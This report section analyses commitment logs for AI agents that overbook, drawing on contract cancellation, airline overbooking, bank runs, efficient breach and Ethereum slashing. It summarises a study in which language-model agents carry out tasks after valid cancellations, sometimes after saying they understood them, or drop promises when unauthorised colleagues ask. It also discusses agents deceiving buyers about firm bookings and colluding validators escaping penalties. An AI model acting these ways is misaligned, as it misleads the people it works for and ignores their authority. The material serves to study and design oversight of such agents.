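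The next table applies this format to four cases. In each, the agent logs promise 18 to C on 2 March.

| Case | What else is in the log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Mutual amendment** | On 1 March, the agent and B sign the cut to 40 machines | No conflict, since 40 + 60 = 100 |
| **Withdrawal of an unaccepted offer** | On 1 March, the agent alone withdraws promise 17, which was a revocable offer that B had not accepted | No conflict, since B is owed nothing |
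| **Unilateral cancellation** | On 1 March, the agent alone cancels promise 17, which B had accepted | A conflict, since promise 17 still counts |
| **Backdated release** | A monitor reports the conflict on 4 March. On 5 March, the agent logs a release that B signed and dated 1 March | A conflict from 2 to 5 March |

When an amendment increases a promised quantity, the increase should count from the date of the amendment. Otherwise, the agent could promise B one machine in January, sign with C, and then raise B's quantity to 60, which would put B ahead of C for the extra 59 machines.

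A unilateral cancellation belongs in the log even though it doesn't release the agent from its promise. It gives B a week's notice and is signed evidence that the agent doesn't intend to deliver. Some formal models are more lenient. In the life cycle that *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* uses, a promisor that cancels before the promise's condition is met terminates the promise without violating it, but cancelling afterwards is a violation. Such an early termination would hurt B if it had already turned down other machines.

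The backdated release is the hardest case. B may really have signed it on 1 March and the agent may have forgotten to log it, or B may have signed it on 5 March as a favour to the agent. The signature is valid either way, so a monitor can rely only on the date the log received the release. C's machines are safe from 5 March, but the release should not erase the finding that, according to the log, the agent was overcommitted until then. An honest agent can easily avoid this problem by logging B's release before it signs with C.

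### Paying to leave a contract

Sometimes the parties want either side to be able to leave without the other's consent. In *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, Sandholm and Lesser (2001) propose a levelled commitment contract, which specifies what each party must do, the price, and a penalty for each party. Either party can leave without giving a reason by paying its penalty to the other. A high penalty makes the contract nearly binding, and a penalty of zero makes it meaningless.

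Such contracts can allow deals that would otherwise fail. Suppose C is negotiating with the agent but expects a rival quote that is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. The agent expects another buyer to offer between $0 and $110. On average, C can buy the machines elsewhere for $50 and the agent can sell them for $55. No binding price suits both, because C would pay at most $50 and the agent would want at least $55.

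Sandholm and Lesser's solution is a price of $52.50, with a penalty of $30 for C and $20 for the agent. C leaves if its rival quote is below $22.50, because the quote plus the penalty is then less than the price. The agent has to decide first, and it leaves only for an offer above about $87. This is more than the $72.50 needed to cover the price and its own penalty, because if the agent stays, C might leave and pay it $30. On average, C pays about $46 and the agent earns about $62, so both do better than without a contract.

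Sandholm and Lesser recommend levelled commitment partly because an agent can offer the same thing to several parties and pay to leave all but one of the resulting contracts. If B and C both sign contracts with a $20 exit, the agent has promised each of them "60 machines or $20". It can keep both promises if it has the $20. The log should show the exit price next to the quantity so C doesn't mistake a cheap option for a firm booking.

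To record an exit, the leaving party would sign an entry that points to the contract and names the exit clause. The entry should also include a receipt for the penalty, because an exit without payment is only a unilateral cancellation. Ideally, a payment provider would sign the receipt, since the other party could otherwise block the exit by refusing to acknowledge the money. Sandholm and Lesser suggest that penalties could rise over time to discourage agents from repeatedly leaving and rejoining deals. The amount owed would then depend on the exit date in the log.

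Both parties may want to leave a contract at the same time. The contract can require both to pay a penalty or neither, but each then has a reason to wait. If the other leaves first, the party that waited can collect the penalty by claiming that it wanted to stay. To prevent this, each party can send its decision encrypted and reveal the key only after receiving the other's encrypted decision. A log could do the same by recording sealed values.

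*Designing Electronic Markets for Defeasible-based Contractual Agents* (2013) notes that penalty clauses may not cover everything that happens, and that a party may use legal doctrines to avoid paying an agreed penalty. A valid exit entry therefore won't always settle the dispute.

### When an agent listens to the wrong person

The log can require B's signature, but an agent may still act on a cancellation from someone who had no right to make it. Wei and colleagues tested whether language models can tell valid cancellations from invalid ones. They used the creditor rule, under which only the person to whom the agent made the promise, or someone authorised by that person or by the operator's policy, can release the agent. A manager therefore can't cancel a promise to a subordinate by rank alone.

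In each test, the agent is a shared assistant in a company chat. Alice asks it to do something once a condition is met, such as ordering monitor arms when a quote arrives, and it promises to do so. Later someone may try to cancel the request, and after 1 or 20 further steps the condition is met. Combining 15 situations, 2 policies, 2 delays, 8 tasks and 3 wordings gives 1,440 episodes. The results come from the 1,080 episodes not used to tune the prompts.

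The situations vary in who speaks and how. Alice may cancel the request herself or through someone she has named, but a colleague, her manager or a bot may also try to cancel it. If a colleague says Alice no longer needs the order, the agent should ask her, but if the colleague says the order is impossible, the agent should check whether that is true.

An agent can fail by carrying out a promise after a valid release, which Wei and colleagues call override, or by dropping it when told to by someone without authority, which they call unauthorised release. They measured both because an agent could avoid override by obeying every cancellation, or unauthorised release by ignoring every cancellation. Strict accuracy sometimes also required the agent to tell Alice what had happened.

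| Model | Override, no policy → policy | Unauthorised release, no policy → policy | Strict accuracy, no policy → policy → policy and ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% → 62% | 18% → 13% | 32% → 44% → 48% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53% → 43% | 19% → 5% | 36% → 59% → 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% → 25% | 61% → 56% | 25% → 35% → 40% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% → 8% | 64% → 21% | 35% → 63% → 73% |
| gpt-6-luna | 21% → 49% | 58% → 24% | 29% → 49% → 83% |
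| gpt-6.1-sol | 0% → 0% | 28% → 1% | 50% → 81% → not tested |

Qwen3.5-9B often replied that it understood the cancellation, then carried out the task anyway a few turns later. Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-6.1-sol kept track of cancellations but were too ready to obey them. Without a policy, they dropped the promise after a colleague's direct request in 89% and 83% of runs, respectively. Llama's 61% rate has a different explanation, since it dropped promises about as often when nobody had cancelled anything.

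The policy was one paragraph stating the creditor rule and telling the agent to check with the requester if anyone else tried to cancel. It greatly reduced unauthorised releases by Qwen3.8-27B and the two GPT models, but did little to stop override, which became more common with gpt-6-luna.

Most models also let a colleague revive a promise after Alice had cancelled. When the colleague said to go ahead, five of the six models did so in 67% to 100% of runs without a policy, and gpt-6.1-sol did so in 8%. A log should therefore require the promisor to sign a new promise instead of letting anyone reopen a released one.

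Wei and colleagues then gave five models a private ledger for recording their promises and any changes. With the ledger but not the policy, override fell to 6% or less in four of the models. But the models recorded invalid cancellations as releases in 42% to 85% of the relevant runs, and then acted on them. With both the ledger and the policy, gpt-6-luna recorded no invalid releases, and its strict accuracy was 83%, up from 49% with the policy alone. The other four models improved by 4 to 10 points, too little to rule out chance.

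The ledger has to record whether a promise is still open. The researchers showed the models a note that correctly named whom the promise was owed to but still listed the promise as open after Alice had cancelled it. Override rose in three of the four models prone to it. Adding the cancellation to the note cut override by more than half in most models, though not in Llama.

The results come from a scripted, English-language workplace where only Alice answers the agent's questions. Each episode has one agent and one promise to track, so the tests don't show how well a model would manage promises to competing buyers. The ledger was also private. In a shared log, the signature check would block an invalid release even if the agent believed it was valid, but the agent might still give B's machines away.

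### Lost memory, duplicate agents and stolen keys

An agent can promise 120 machines without meaning to deceive anyone. It may sign with C in a new session, with no memory of its contract with B. The log can serve as its memory if the agent reads its own open promises there before signing a new one. An agent that keeps private notes can also log a hash of them, as in Maintainer's Agent Record. The agent can then detect later changes to the notes, but the hash doesn't show that the notes were true or complete.

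Two copies of an agent can make the same mistake even if neither forgets anything. Each reads the log, finds 100 free machines and promises 60 of them. If both copies number their promises 17, they also produce proof of equivocation, much as a blockchain validator can when its backup starts signing while the main machine is still running. The principal can avoid this by having one program number and sign every promise, or by giving each copy its own key and 50 of the machines and recording the split in the log.

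A repeated message can look like a double promise too. If the agent's connection fails, it may send B's promise again as number 18, and it will then appear to have promised B 120 machines. Wang and colleagues' system returns the existing record when it receives a duplicate request. A commitment log could do this if the agent attached the same request identifier to both attempts.

A proof of conflict doesn't show which of these happened, and a dishonest agent can always claim to have forgotten. B and C are short of machines either way, so it is reasonable to make the principal compensate them without proof of deceit. Finding the agent dishonest should require more evidence, such as false answers to C's questions or a pattern of similar conflicts. An agent that reports its own conflict before anyone else notices deserves more benefit of the doubt.

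Stolen keys are harder because the agent may not have signed the promise. Suppose a thief copies the agent's key on 2 March and promises 60 machines to C on 3 March, and the principal logs a revocation of the key on 5 March. Any promise that reaches the log after the revocation is invalid, even if the thief dates it 3 March. But the log can't show whether the agent or the thief signed the promise to C. According to Maintainer, the period between theft and revocation "cannot be closed, only bounded".

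Maintainer also says that a log makes it permanently possible to decide whether a signature came before or after a revocation, but this is true only if someone logged the signature in time. If the agent gave B a genuine promise on 1 March and B waited until 6 March to log it, the log can't distinguish the promise from a forgery. B therefore has good reason to log the promise at once.

The log also can't prove that a key was stolen. A principal caught promising 120 machines could revoke its key and blame promise 18 on a thief. One solution is to hold the principal to every promise logged before the revocation. This protects C and gives the principal a reason to guard its key and report a theft quickly, but it can be very expensive for a small business whose key really was stolen. The Agent Record requires registries to disclose how each key is held, for example by the agent itself, by a platform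 or in secure hardware. C could use this information to decide how large a promise to accept from the agent.

Maintainer labels a revocation that relies only on a registry login as weaker than one signed with the key being revoked. But a thief who has the key can also sign a revocation and lock the agent out. If the agent loses its key, it can regain its identity only through a recovery method that it logged beforehand, such as a spare key kept offline. Without one, the agent can no longer sign an amendment to promise 17, although B can still release the agent from it.

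## When promising more than can be delivered is efficient

An agent may also promise 120 machines on purpose without cheating anyone. If buyers rarely use everything they book, a seller that promises only what it could deliver to all of them at once will leave machines idle and have to charge more for the rest. Airlines, cloud companies and banks make more promises than they could keep at the same time, and the capacity rule would flag them all.

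### Selling 105 tickets for 100 seats

Suppose an airline sells 105 tickets for a plane with 100 seats, and each passenger has a 10% chance of not turning up, independently of the others. More than 100 passengers appear only if four or fewer stay away. The chance that exactly k stay away is

C(105, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁵⁻ᵏ

where C(105, k) is the number of ways to pick k passengers out of 105. Adding this up for k = 0 to 4 gives about 1.7%. On average, the airline turns away one passenger every 43 flights.

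If a non-refundable ticket costs $200, the five extra tickets bring in $1,000 per flight. If each passenger left behind gets $800, the airline can expect to pay about $19 per flight in compensation. Travellers can benefit too, because more of them get the flight they want and the airline can spread its costs over more tickets. But the risk rises quickly as the airline sells more tickets, and with 110 sold, the chance that too many people show up is 33%.

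The calculation depends on passengers staying away independently. In each row of the next table, the average passenger still has a 10% chance of being absent:

| Why passengers stay away | Chance that more than 100 appear | Average number left behind | Expected compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reasons | 1.7% | 0.02 | $19 |
| Partly missed connections, so the rate is 5% on half the flights and 15% on the other half | 20% | 0.38 | $300 |
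| One tour group bought every ticket, and its members all come or all stay at home | 90% | 4.5 | $3,600 |

In the last case, the airline pays out far more than the $1,000 it earns from the extra tickets. An airline that knows only its average no-show rate can't tell these cases apart. The rental agent has a similar problem because it has only two large buyers, and both may need their machines in the same busy week.

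### Paying volunteers to wait

When too many passengers appear for an overbooked flight, someone has to stay behind. In 1967 the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, accepted "carefully controlled" overbooking. According to BloombergQuint's *The Airline Industry* (2017), the board required airlines to give each bumped passenger a voucher worth the price of the flight. Staff chose whom to bump and did not always admit why. FEE, a free-market think tank, cites an American Airlines handbook that told employees never to give an oversold passenger a written admission of error by the airline.

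The economist Julian Simon proposed an auction for overbooked flights in a two-page note in 1968, which Conversable Economist's *Julian Simon's "Almost Practical Solution to Airline Overbooking"* (2017) quotes. Each passenger would write down the smallest payment they would accept to take a later flight, and the airline would pay the lowest bidders. A fixed voucher is too little for someone on the way to a wedding and may be more than a student with a free afternoon would ask for. In an auction, the airline would choose the student, who would bid less.

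The Board began requiring airlines to ask for volunteers in 1978. *The Airline Oversales Auction Plan* (Simon, 1994) notes that airlines could choose the incentive, so they did not have to hold a formal auction. An article from the University of Illinois says that airlines had previously kept overbooking to a minimum because arbitrary bumping angered passengers. It also quotes an estimate that the plan saved the American economy $100 billion. That figure is hard to check because nobody knows how many seats would otherwise have stayed empty.

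Today most passengers who give up a seat do so voluntarily. The Office of Aviation Consumer Protection's *Air Travel Consumer Report* (2026) counts 70,998 volunteers and 3,376 involuntary bumps among 231.7 million passengers on US airlines from April to June 2026. That is 0.15 involuntary bumps per 10,000 passengers, down from 0.33 a year earlier. Delta's network had 27,806 volunteers and no involuntary bumps, while Frontier had 498 volunteers and 1,016 involuntary bumps. The figures include passengers who lost their seats because the airline switched to a smaller plane, so they don't measure the effect of overbooking alone.

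Frontier carried far fewer passengers than Delta, so the difference in involuntary bumps probably has more to do with how the airlines treat oversold flights than with luck. An airline has a financial reason to find volunteers, because US rules can entitle a passenger bumped involuntarily to 400% of the one-way fare, up to $2,150, according to Flight Wisdom's *Bumped From an Oversold Flight?*

A volunteer releases the airline from its promise in return for payment. The rental agent could buy such a release too, after asking B and C how much each would want for giving up 20 machines. If B can postpone its work for $300 and C would lose $5,000, paying B is much better than following the order of the log entries.

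### Overcommitted computers

Data centres also overbook, a practice called overcommitment or oversubscription. Customers reserve enough computing power for their busiest moments, but these rarely coincide. *Take it to the Limit* (Bashir, Deng and colleagues, 2021) analysed Google's records and found that, at the median, the peaks of the individual tasks on a machine added up to almost 50% more than the machine's own peak.

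Bashir and colleagues then had software predict each machine's future peak usage and accept new tasks as long as that prediction left room for them. They ran it on about 12,000 of Google's machines for 32 days. The software created over 16% more usable processor capacity than a policy without overcommitment would have, while Google's existing method created over 10% more. Tasks also spent less time waiting for a processor than under the existing method, because the busiest machines were less crowded. But both methods overcommitted the machines, so the trial doesn't show that overcommitment itself makes tasks run faster.

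Google's trial used the company's own workloads, whereas *Coach* (Reidys, Zardoshti and colleagues, 2025) studied over a million virtual machines rented from Microsoft's cloud, Azure. A virtual machine is a share of a physical computer that behaves like a separate one. Most used less than half of their processor capacity on average. Some were busiest at noon and others at night, so the paper's system, also called Coach, puts machines with different busy times on the same computer. It also divides each customer's allocation into a guaranteed part and a part that depends on what the others are using.

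In simulations, this let Azure host up to about 26% more virtual machines. On a real server, a small key-value database took up to 2.35 times as long to answer its slowest requests when all of its memory was oversubscribed, but at most 10% longer when Coach guaranteed part of the memory. In a separate test, the researchers deliberately caused a memory shortage, and programs took up to 4.3 times as long to run. Moving idle data out of memory and taking other early countermeasures reduced this to 1.3 times.

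Customers bear this risk, sometimes without knowing it. *Risk-aware Adaptive Virtual CPU Oversubscription in Microsoft Cloud* (2024) warns that aggressive oversubscription unfairly penalises an uncertain number of users and may damage the provider's reputation and require it to pay compensation. Reidys and colleagues report that users often want to know whether their machines are oversubscribed, and suggest offering such machines as a cheaper option.

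### Why depositors may all want their money at once

Banks promise depositors their money on demand but keep only part of it in cash and lend out the rest, a practice called fractional reserve banking. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) explained why this helps depositors and why it can fail suddenly. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) gives a numerical example.

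One hundred people have $1 each. They can invest it in a project that pays $2 after two years but returns only the $1 if they withdraw after one. Twenty-five of them will need their money after one year, but nobody knows in advance who. Anyone who invests alone therefore gets either $1 or $2.

A bank can offer something in between by collecting the $100, investing it, and promising $1.28 to anyone who withdraws after one year. If only the 25 people in need withdraw then, the bank pays out $32. The remaining $68 grows to $136, which gives the other 75 people about $1.81 each. The average payout is slightly lower than before, but cautious savers prefer it because the unlucky ones lose less. This works because the bank can predict how many people will need money early, even though no individual can predict their own needs.

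The bank has promised each of its 100 depositors $1.28 after one year, or $128 in total, but it has only $100. If a depositor who could wait expects 60 people to withdraw, withdrawing is better, because each person who waits would get only about $1.16. Withdrawing is better than waiting whenever more than 56.25% of depositors are expected to withdraw. If 79 people try to withdraw, the bank runs out of money.

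Each depositor therefore does best by doing what the others do, so everyone waiting and everyone withdrawing are both equilibria. A run can ruin a bank even if all its loans are sound. Unlike airline passengers, depositors rush to claim what they were promised when they expect others to, so their demand can become correlated even if their actual needs are independent.

One remedy is to suspend withdrawals after the first 25. Those who can wait then know that enough will be left for them, so they have no reason to withdraw early. But if 30 people need their money that year, five of them won't get it in time.

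With deposit insurance, the government instead guarantees every deposit and can raise taxes to pay for it. The guarantee removes depositors' reason to run, so in the simplest version of the model the government never has to pay out. A private insurer would need large reserves to make the same promise believable. Diamond and Dybvig didn't model risky lending, but they acknowledged that insurance can affect how much risk a bank's managers take and would probably have to come with regulation.

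### Breaking a promise and paying for it

An airline that overbooks accepts in advance that it may break a few promises. A seller may also decide to break a promise later, when a better offer arrives. The theory of efficient breach holds that this can be desirable if the seller fully compensates the buyer. Robert Birmingham introduced the idea in 1970, and Richard Posner's 1972 textbook made it influential.

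Klass (2014), in *Efficient Breach*, gives the example of a seller that can produce only 100 units and has promised them to a buyer for $10 each. Each unit costs $8 to make, and the seller and the buyer both expect a profit of $2 per unit. A third party then offers $13 per unit because it can use the units more cheaply than the buyer can.

The usual legal remedy, expectation damages, gives the buyer the profit it would have made if the seller had kept its promise. The seller can therefore take the new offer, pay the buyer $2 per unit and keep $3. The buyer is no worse off, and the units go to the company that can get the most value from them. If the third party had offered only $11, the seller would have had $1 left after damages, less than it would earn by keeping its promise, so it would have kept it.

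Critics object that compensation is often too low. Suppose the buyer also loses a regular customer because of the breach, and with that customer another $4 per unit that the buyer can't prove in court. The seller still gains $1 by breaking its promise and the third party gains $2, but the buyer loses $4, so the three are worse off overall. Legal costs add to the problem, especially when the amounts are small. Klass says few economically minded scholars would now defend the simple theory, although more careful versions still leave room for efficient breach.

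Other critics object to breaking a promise even when the promisee is fully compensated. According to *A Critique of the Efficient Performance Hypothesis* (2007), they hold that promisors give up the right to choose not to perform. Shiffrin (2009), in *Could breach of contract be immoral?*, argues that some breaches deserve blame as well as compensation. She objects to a law that withholds punitive damages to avoid discouraging efficient breaches.

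Defenders of efficient breach reply that whether a breach is immoral depends on what the parties agreed. In an example from Shavell (2009), a seller promises to clear snow, but the seller's equipment is stolen. If the contract says that the seller need not clear snow after a theft, the seller has no moral duty to do so. Markovits and Schwartz (2011), in *The Myth of Efficient Breach*, go further and interpret ordinary commercial contracts as promises to deliver or pay, so that paying would keep the promise. Shiffrin (2012), in *Must I Mean What You Think I Should Have Said?*, rejects this interpretation.

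AI agents can avoid much of this dispute by writing the option to pay instead of delivering into the contract, as in levelled commitment. But if the contract with B simply says "60 machines", the log should not treat a later payment as something B agreed to in advance. The agent still broke its promise, even if the payment settles B's claim.

### What the log should record

A quantity and a date are not enough to distinguish acceptable overbooking from double-dealing. B's contract for the 60 machines could add these fields:

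| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed | 40 machines |
| If available | Another 20 machines |
| Service level | All 60 machines in at least 98% of weeks |
| Compensation | $50 for each missing machine, within 24 hours |
| Total claims | At most 120 machines, against a capacity of 100 |
| Notice | B has read and signed these terms |

The total has to be a ceiling because B signs first, when the agent has promised only 60 machines. Telling C about the overbooking later would not help B.

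If C signs the same terms, a monitor can make two checks. First, the guaranteed parts add up to 80, within the capacity of 100. Second, the largest possible shortage is 20 machines, so the agent needs $1,000 for compensation. If it has set that money aside, it can keep both contracts in every case by delivering machines or paying. The promises are then consistent, although the original capacity rule would have reported a conflict.

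The service level is harder to check, because one bad week is compatible with a 98% target. But if a seller falls short in 10 weeks out of 100, bad luck is unlikely to be the reason. If the weeks are independent, a seller that met its target would do that badly less than once in 10,000 times. The log would need delivery records to show this, and one cause that affects many weeks, such as a long power cut, could still make an honest seller look bad.

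The agent can promise 120 machines without doing anything wrong if both buyers knew about the ceiling and accepted the terms, provided it doesn't hide the overbooking and pays what it owes. If it told C that C's booking was firm, it deceived C, even if B needs fewer machines that week and C gets all of its own. C still took a risk without knowing it and may have paid too much.

Disclosure has to be specific to be useful. A standard clause that "availability may vary" gives C almost no information about whether the agent has promised 101 machines or 500. C can judge the risk much better if it knows the total promised, its guaranteed share and the compensation. It also needs to know whether the other buyers are likely to be busy at the same time, which the agent may know better than anyone.

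### Whether publishing the totals could start a run

Diamond and Dybvig show that anything depositors all observe can start a run if it makes them expect one. Diamond adds that a newspaper story about a bank could start a run even if many readers knew it was inaccurate, because they might expect others to act on it. A log entry showing claims on 120 machines against a capacity of 100 could have the same effect.

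That happens only if buyers can claim early and gain by doing so. Suppose the agent hands out machines on Monday morning, first come, first served. B needs only 30 at first, but it takes all 60 because it fears that C will leave too few for later in the week. C does the same for the same reason, so the agent runs short even though neither buyer needs all its machines yet. If the contracts reserve 40 machines for each buyer and the compensation covers the cost of any missing ones, buyers gain little by rushing.

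Hiding the totals would not remove the danger of a run. In the model, depositors already know how much the bank has promised and what it owns, and a run is still possible. Secrecy can also make a later leak more alarming, because buyers will wonder what else the agent has hidden. It therefore seems better to publish the ceiling from the start, when buyers can still negotiate the price or go elsewhere.

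Publishing live figures on how many machines buyers have claimed is riskier. Diamond remarks that a bank benefits from a large lobby, because passers-by who see a queue in the street may conclude that a run has begun. A log that showed each claim as it arrived would let every buyer see the queue, which could start a run. The operator could instead publish those figures after the rental week. Until then, the agent could use a range proof to show that total promises are still below the ceiling.

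An insurer could also guarantee the compensation, which would give buyers less reason to rush. But an agent whose promises were insured might overbook more, because someone else would pay for the shortage. The insurer would therefore want to see the total promised before setting its price, and would have to watch for buyers whose busy weeks coincide.

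## Forfeited deposits as a penalty for conflicting promises

A promise to pay $50 for each missing machine is worth little if the agent has no money when the rental week arrives. The buyers can instead require a deposit that the agent forfeits if someone proves it broke the rules. Several blockchains require such deposits for the computers that run them, and call the forfeiture slashing. The best-documented example is Ethereum, which has had slashing since December 2020.

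### How Ethereum slashes a validator

Ethereum relies on validators, which propose blocks and vote on which blocks belong to the chain. Slashing works like this:

1. The validator's owner deposits at least 32 ETH, Ethereum's currency, and registers a public key.
2. The validator signs its votes and blocks with the matching secret key.
3. If it signs two statements that break a rule, anyone who has both can send them to the validator that will propose the next block.
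4. That validator includes the pair in its block, and the rest of the network checks the signatures and compares the statements.
5. If they break a rule, the protocol reduces the deposit and removes the offender from the active validators.

Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots and groups 32 slots into an epoch, which has one checkpoint. A validator votes once per epoch. Its vote names a source, which is a checkpoint that most validators have already backed, and a later target that it wants to add. According to eth2book's *Slashing*, a chapter of an online handbook, a validator must not:

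- propose two different blocks for the same slot
- cast two different votes for the same target
- cast a vote that surrounds another of its own votes

A vote surrounds another if its source is earlier and its target is later. If a validator votes from checkpoint 5 to checkpoint 6 and then from 4 to 7, the second vote surrounds the first. The first vote helped make checkpoint 5 final, while the second skips it and could support a rival history without it. A second vote from 6 to 7 would have been allowed.

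The first two rules allow one statement per slot or target, much like the rule against two promises numbered 17. The surround rule is more like the capacity rule, because the two votes have different targets and each is valid alone. A program can still find the conflict by comparing four numbers.

### What a slashed validator loses

The protocol immediately takes the first penalty, which is a fraction of the validator's effective balance, the part of the deposit that counts for voting. According to Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum*, the penalty for a validator with 32 ETH rose from 0.25 ETH to 0.5 ETH and then 1 ETH, or 1/32 of its balance. The Pectra upgrade of May 2025 cut the penalty to 1/4096 of the effective balance, about 0.0078 ETH for the same validator, and raised the maximum effective balance from 32 to 2,048 ETH.

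The second penalty comes 18 days later and depends on how many others broke the rules at about the same time. If B is the validator's effective balance, S the total balance of all validators slashed within 18 days either side, and T the total balance of all active validators, the penalty is

3 × S × B / T, but never more than B

When validators are slashed together, each loses 3% of its balance if the group holds 1% of the total stake, and its entire balance if the group holds a third or more.

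The offender also can't withdraw what remains for about 36 days, during which the protocol charges it for missing votes even if it keeps voting. The next table shows all three losses for a validator that breaks the rules alone. *Ethereum's Pectra Upgrade* (Modali and Natale, 2025) provides the figures for the second penalty, and those for missed votes come from eth2book's estimate for a network of 500,000 validators. Ethereum has since roughly doubled in size, so the loss from missed votes is now somewhat smaller.

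| Loss | 32 ETH deposit | 2,048 ETH deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Initial penalty | 0.0078 ETH | 0.5 ETH |
| Penalty after 18 days | 0.00009 ETH | 0.37 ETH |
| Missed votes over 36 days | Up to 0.08 ETH | Up to 5.3 ETH |

Since Pectra, a lone offender with 32 ETH loses less than 0.3% of its deposit, down from more than 3%. The staking company Kiln says the new rules are meant to be more lenient towards operator errors that don't threaten the network.

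These amounts have not changed in 2026. The next upgrade, Glamsterdam, will reach a test network on 15 December, but developers have not set a date for the main network, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026). The draft rules in Ethereum's *Gloas* stop slashed validators from being chosen to propose blocks, but none of the features they list changes the penalties.

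### Accidental double-signing

Slashing is rare on Ethereum, which had over a million active validators in May 2025. Rated's *Slashings* counted 573 slashed validators in 151 events by June 2026, with no more than 77 in one incident.

One of the larger incidents, on 10 September 2025, involved validators on SSV, a network that spreads each validator's work across several operators. SSV Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2025) says that one validator was slashed at 11:51 UTC and another 39 about an hour and a half later, which explains why some reports give 39 and others 40. The 39 belonged to the staking company Ankr, which had mistakenly started a second copy of them outside SSV during maintenance, using the same keys. The two copies cast different votes.

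SSV Labs had not found the cause of the first case, but its logs contained only one of the two conflicting signatures. SSV Labs has an interest in clearing its software of blame, although Ankr's admission supports its account of the other 39. The losses are also uncertain. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* reported that one validator lost 0.3 ETH, but an initial penalty of that size would require a balance of about 1,200 ETH.

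According to eth2book, every slashing but one appears to have come from an operator running the same keys on two machines. The exception was a validator that attacked a block-delivery service. The proof looks the same in either case, because two signatures show that someone used the key twice but not why.

Ethereum partly avoids this problem by increasing the penalty with the scale of the offense. One double vote among a million does no harm, but offenders with a third of the stake could split the chain. However, a large operator can make the same mistake on thousands of validators at once, and it would then pay as if it had planned an attack. This approach also wouldn't suit the rental contracts, because if the agent promises 120 machines, C may be 20 short even when every other agent keeps its promises.

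Some blockchains have run for years without automatic slashing. *Bringing Slashing to Solana*, an undated report by Helius, a company that works on the Solana blockchain, says that nobody had ever slashed a Solana validator. In September 2022, one validator's main and spare machines both produced blocks for the same slots, which caused an outage. Solana's developers planned to start with a program that checks and records proofs of duplicate blocks but takes no money. A commitment log without deposits would work in much the same way, and buyers would have to avoid agents with bad records themselves.

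### When the offenders control the penalty

*Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) describes how validators can recruit accomplices for an attack without risking their deposits. The usual argument for slashing assumes they can't, because a validator that signs two conflicting blocks to see who will join gives others the evidence to slash it. In this attack, validators first sign up through a public program, which breaks no rule because they haven't yet signed any conflicting blocks. If too few sign up by the deadline, nobody attacks and nobody loses anything. If enough do, they control which transactions enter the chain, so they can sign two conflicting histories, keep the evidence out of both and withdraw their deposits.

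Chung and Liu-Zhang prove that following this plan is an equilibrium even if the gain is tiny compared with the deposits. If the protocol rewards informers, the plotters can require each other to post a second deposit, which they lose if anyone in the group is slashed. The attack is idealised, since it needs more voting power than it takes to break the chain's safety, and the model leaves out any later fall in the currency's value. Chung and Liu-Zhang accept that slashing may still be useful against carelessness.

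The plan works because the validators who deserve the penalty also have to carry it out. A borrower's collateral is different, because the bank seizes it. The rental agent's deposit should therefore be held somewhere the agents don't control, such as a bank, the marketplace or a blockchain on which they have little voting power.

### How large the deposit has to be

Suppose a double promise would earn the agent G. If caught, it loses its deposit D and future business worth F, and the chance of this is p. On average, cheating earns it G − p(D + F), so the penalty deters a profit-seeking agent only if

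p(D + F) > G, or equivalently D > G/p − F

In thousands of dollars, let the gain be 50, the chance of detection 80% and the future business worth 20. Then 50/0.8 is 62.5, and subtracting 20 leaves 42.5, so the deposit must exceed $42,500. The required deposit rises quickly as detection gets worse:

| Chance of detection | Deposit must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% | $30,000 |
| 80% | $42,500 |
| 50% | $80,000 |
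| 20% | $230,000 |

A log that raised the chance of detection from 20% to 80% would cut the required deposit by more than four fifths.

In this formula, p is the chance that the agent loses its deposit, which may be lower than the chance that someone notices the conflict. Helius describes how a Solana validator could withdraw its stake before anyone reported its offence, and suggests a longer waiting period for withdrawals. The rental agent's deposit should likewise stay locked until the rental week is over and the buyers have had time to complain.

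The formula also assumes that the agent keeps its gain. If a court would also make the principal return the $50,000, getting caught would cost $50,000 + $20,000 = $70,000 even without a deposit. At 80% detection, the expected loss is $56,000, which exceeds the gain. Deposits therefore matter most when buyers can't identify the principal or can't realistically sue it.

The value of future business is harder to estimate. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an AI agent whose good reputation attracts more customers. That gives it more to lose by cheating, but customers also trust it with more money, so it has more to gain. A deposit that was large enough for a new agent may be too small once the agent is popular. The threat of lost business is also weaker if the agent can return under a new identity.

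### One deposit behind many promises

An agent might show the same $42,500 deposit to ten pairs of buyers and make conflicting promises to the two buyers in each pair. It would gain $500,000 but could lose the deposit and its future business only once. If each conflict has an independent 80% chance of being detected, at least one almost certainly will be, but the deposit would still have to exceed $480,000 to deter the agent.

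Some blockchain services let a validator use one deposit to back its work for several services, a practice called restaking. By 2025, restaking networks had attracted over $20 billion. *Elastic Restaking Networks* (2025) points out that validators could cheat several services together and forfeit the deposit only once. In its proposed system, the amounts pledged to different services may add up to more than the deposit, but whatever remains after one loss is used to cover the other pledges.

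Another precaution is to ensure that attacks cost more than they earn by a safety margin. Durvasula and Roughgarden (2024) prove in *Robust Restaking Networks* that if this margin is always at least 10%, a sudden loss of 0.1% of all deposits can't grow into a loss of more than 1.1%.

An agent can promise the same deposit twice, so a commitment log should apply the capacity rule to deposits too. Ethereum's draft rules for Glamsterdam do this for builders, the businesses that assemble blocks and bid to have validators use them. A builder's balance must cover the new bid, all its pending payments and a minimum deposit. A builder with a balance of 10 ETH, 6 ETH of pending payments and a 1 ETH minimum deposit can bid no more than 3 ETH.

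### Which conflicts a program can punish

The rental agent could break its promises in several ways, and they call for different procedures:

| What happened | What someone has to check | Suitable procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Two different promises numbered 17 | Two signatures | A small automatic penalty |
| Promises of 120 machines with a capacity of 100 | The promises, the capacity statement and any releases | Automatic compensation if the agent doesn't fix the shortage by a deadline |
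| "Priority access" for both B and C | What the words mean | A judge or arbitrator |

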